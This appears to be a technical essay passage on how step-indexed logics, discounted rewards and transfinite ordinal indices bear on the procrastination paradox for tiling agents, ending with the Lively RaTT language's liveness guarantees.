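Program verifiers and agent theorists have ended up with nearly the same restriction on goals. Step-indexed logics suit safety properties better than liveness properties. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* admits that its proposed agents are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, and restricts their goals to remove the problem. It requires that if a sequence of actions fails to achieve the goal, some finite beginning of the sequence already guarantees failure, which is the usual definition of a safety property. Fallenstein's endless chain of sound theories has a similar limit, since each theory trusts the next only about Π₁ sentences, which a single counterexample can refute.

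The restriction allows more than it may seem to. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to agents that compare expected rewards, by giving later rewards less weight, so that the weights of all time steps have a finite sum. Suppose we add up the rewards only as far as some time T. The rewards after T can't add more than the sum of the remaining weights. "This action is at least as good as the default" is then equivalent to the following statement about all times T and T′:

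the action's weighted rewards up to T, plus the sum of the weights after T, are at least the default's weighted rewards up to T′.

If the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are computable fractions, we can check each case by a finite calculation. The whole comparison is then a Π₁ sentence, and an agent can trust its successor's proof of it. With such weights, pressing the button very late is worth almost nothing and never pressing it is worth nothing, so an agent whose theorems are true can't prove that endless delay is as good as pressing now.

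Such weights also change what the agent values. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant asks whether there is any time t for which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilization to last t steps and then die as to last indefinitely, and an agent with these weights has to say that there is.

Another approach is to keep "eventually" as a goal but demand a number. The plain statement "for some n, the machine at step n presses the button" contains no ▷, so Löb induction can't establish it for idle. If we put n copies of ▷ in front of "the machine at step n presses the button", the problem returns, because at any finite index we can choose an n large enough to make the statement true for free. The ordinal indices of Transfinite Iris, which Spies uses to extend step-indexing to liveness, exclude this trick. At the index ω, one particular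 n has to work, and for idle none does. (The recursive definition of Eventually remains useless even there, because Löb induction is valid for ordinals too.)

Ordinals play a similar role for agents. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a participant reports that a version of parametric polymorphism with ordinals can express the goal of getting something done eventually, while letting the agent wait before it commits to a deadline. An agent that starts at ω has no deadline yet, but its first step down takes it to a finite number, after which only finitely many steps remain.

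The post's attempt to use ordinals failed at this point because its proof replaced an ordinal by the one just before it, and ω has no immediate predecessor. The transfinite ▷ doesn't require a predecessor, since ▷P holds at an index if P holds at every smaller index. We can then justify □P → ▷P by induction on ordinals, as before. For instance, if all theorems hold at every index below ω, then a provable P holds at all those indices, so ▷P holds at ω.

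A programming language can support both guarded recursion and guarantees that something will eventually happen, if it keeps the two kinds of "later" separate. *Diamonds Are Not Forever* (Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg, 2021) presents Lively RaTT, a language for programs that react to inputs over time. It has a guarded fixed-point operator and an "until" type, taken from temporal logic, for values that keep arriving until some event occurs. Bahr and colleagues prove that programs of these types have the termination and liveness properties expected from temporal logic, so the event does occur. A parent could use such a type to check that a successor's code doesn't postpone an action forever. If the successor presses the button only when it finds a suitable proof, type checking would still require a guarantee that the search succeeds.
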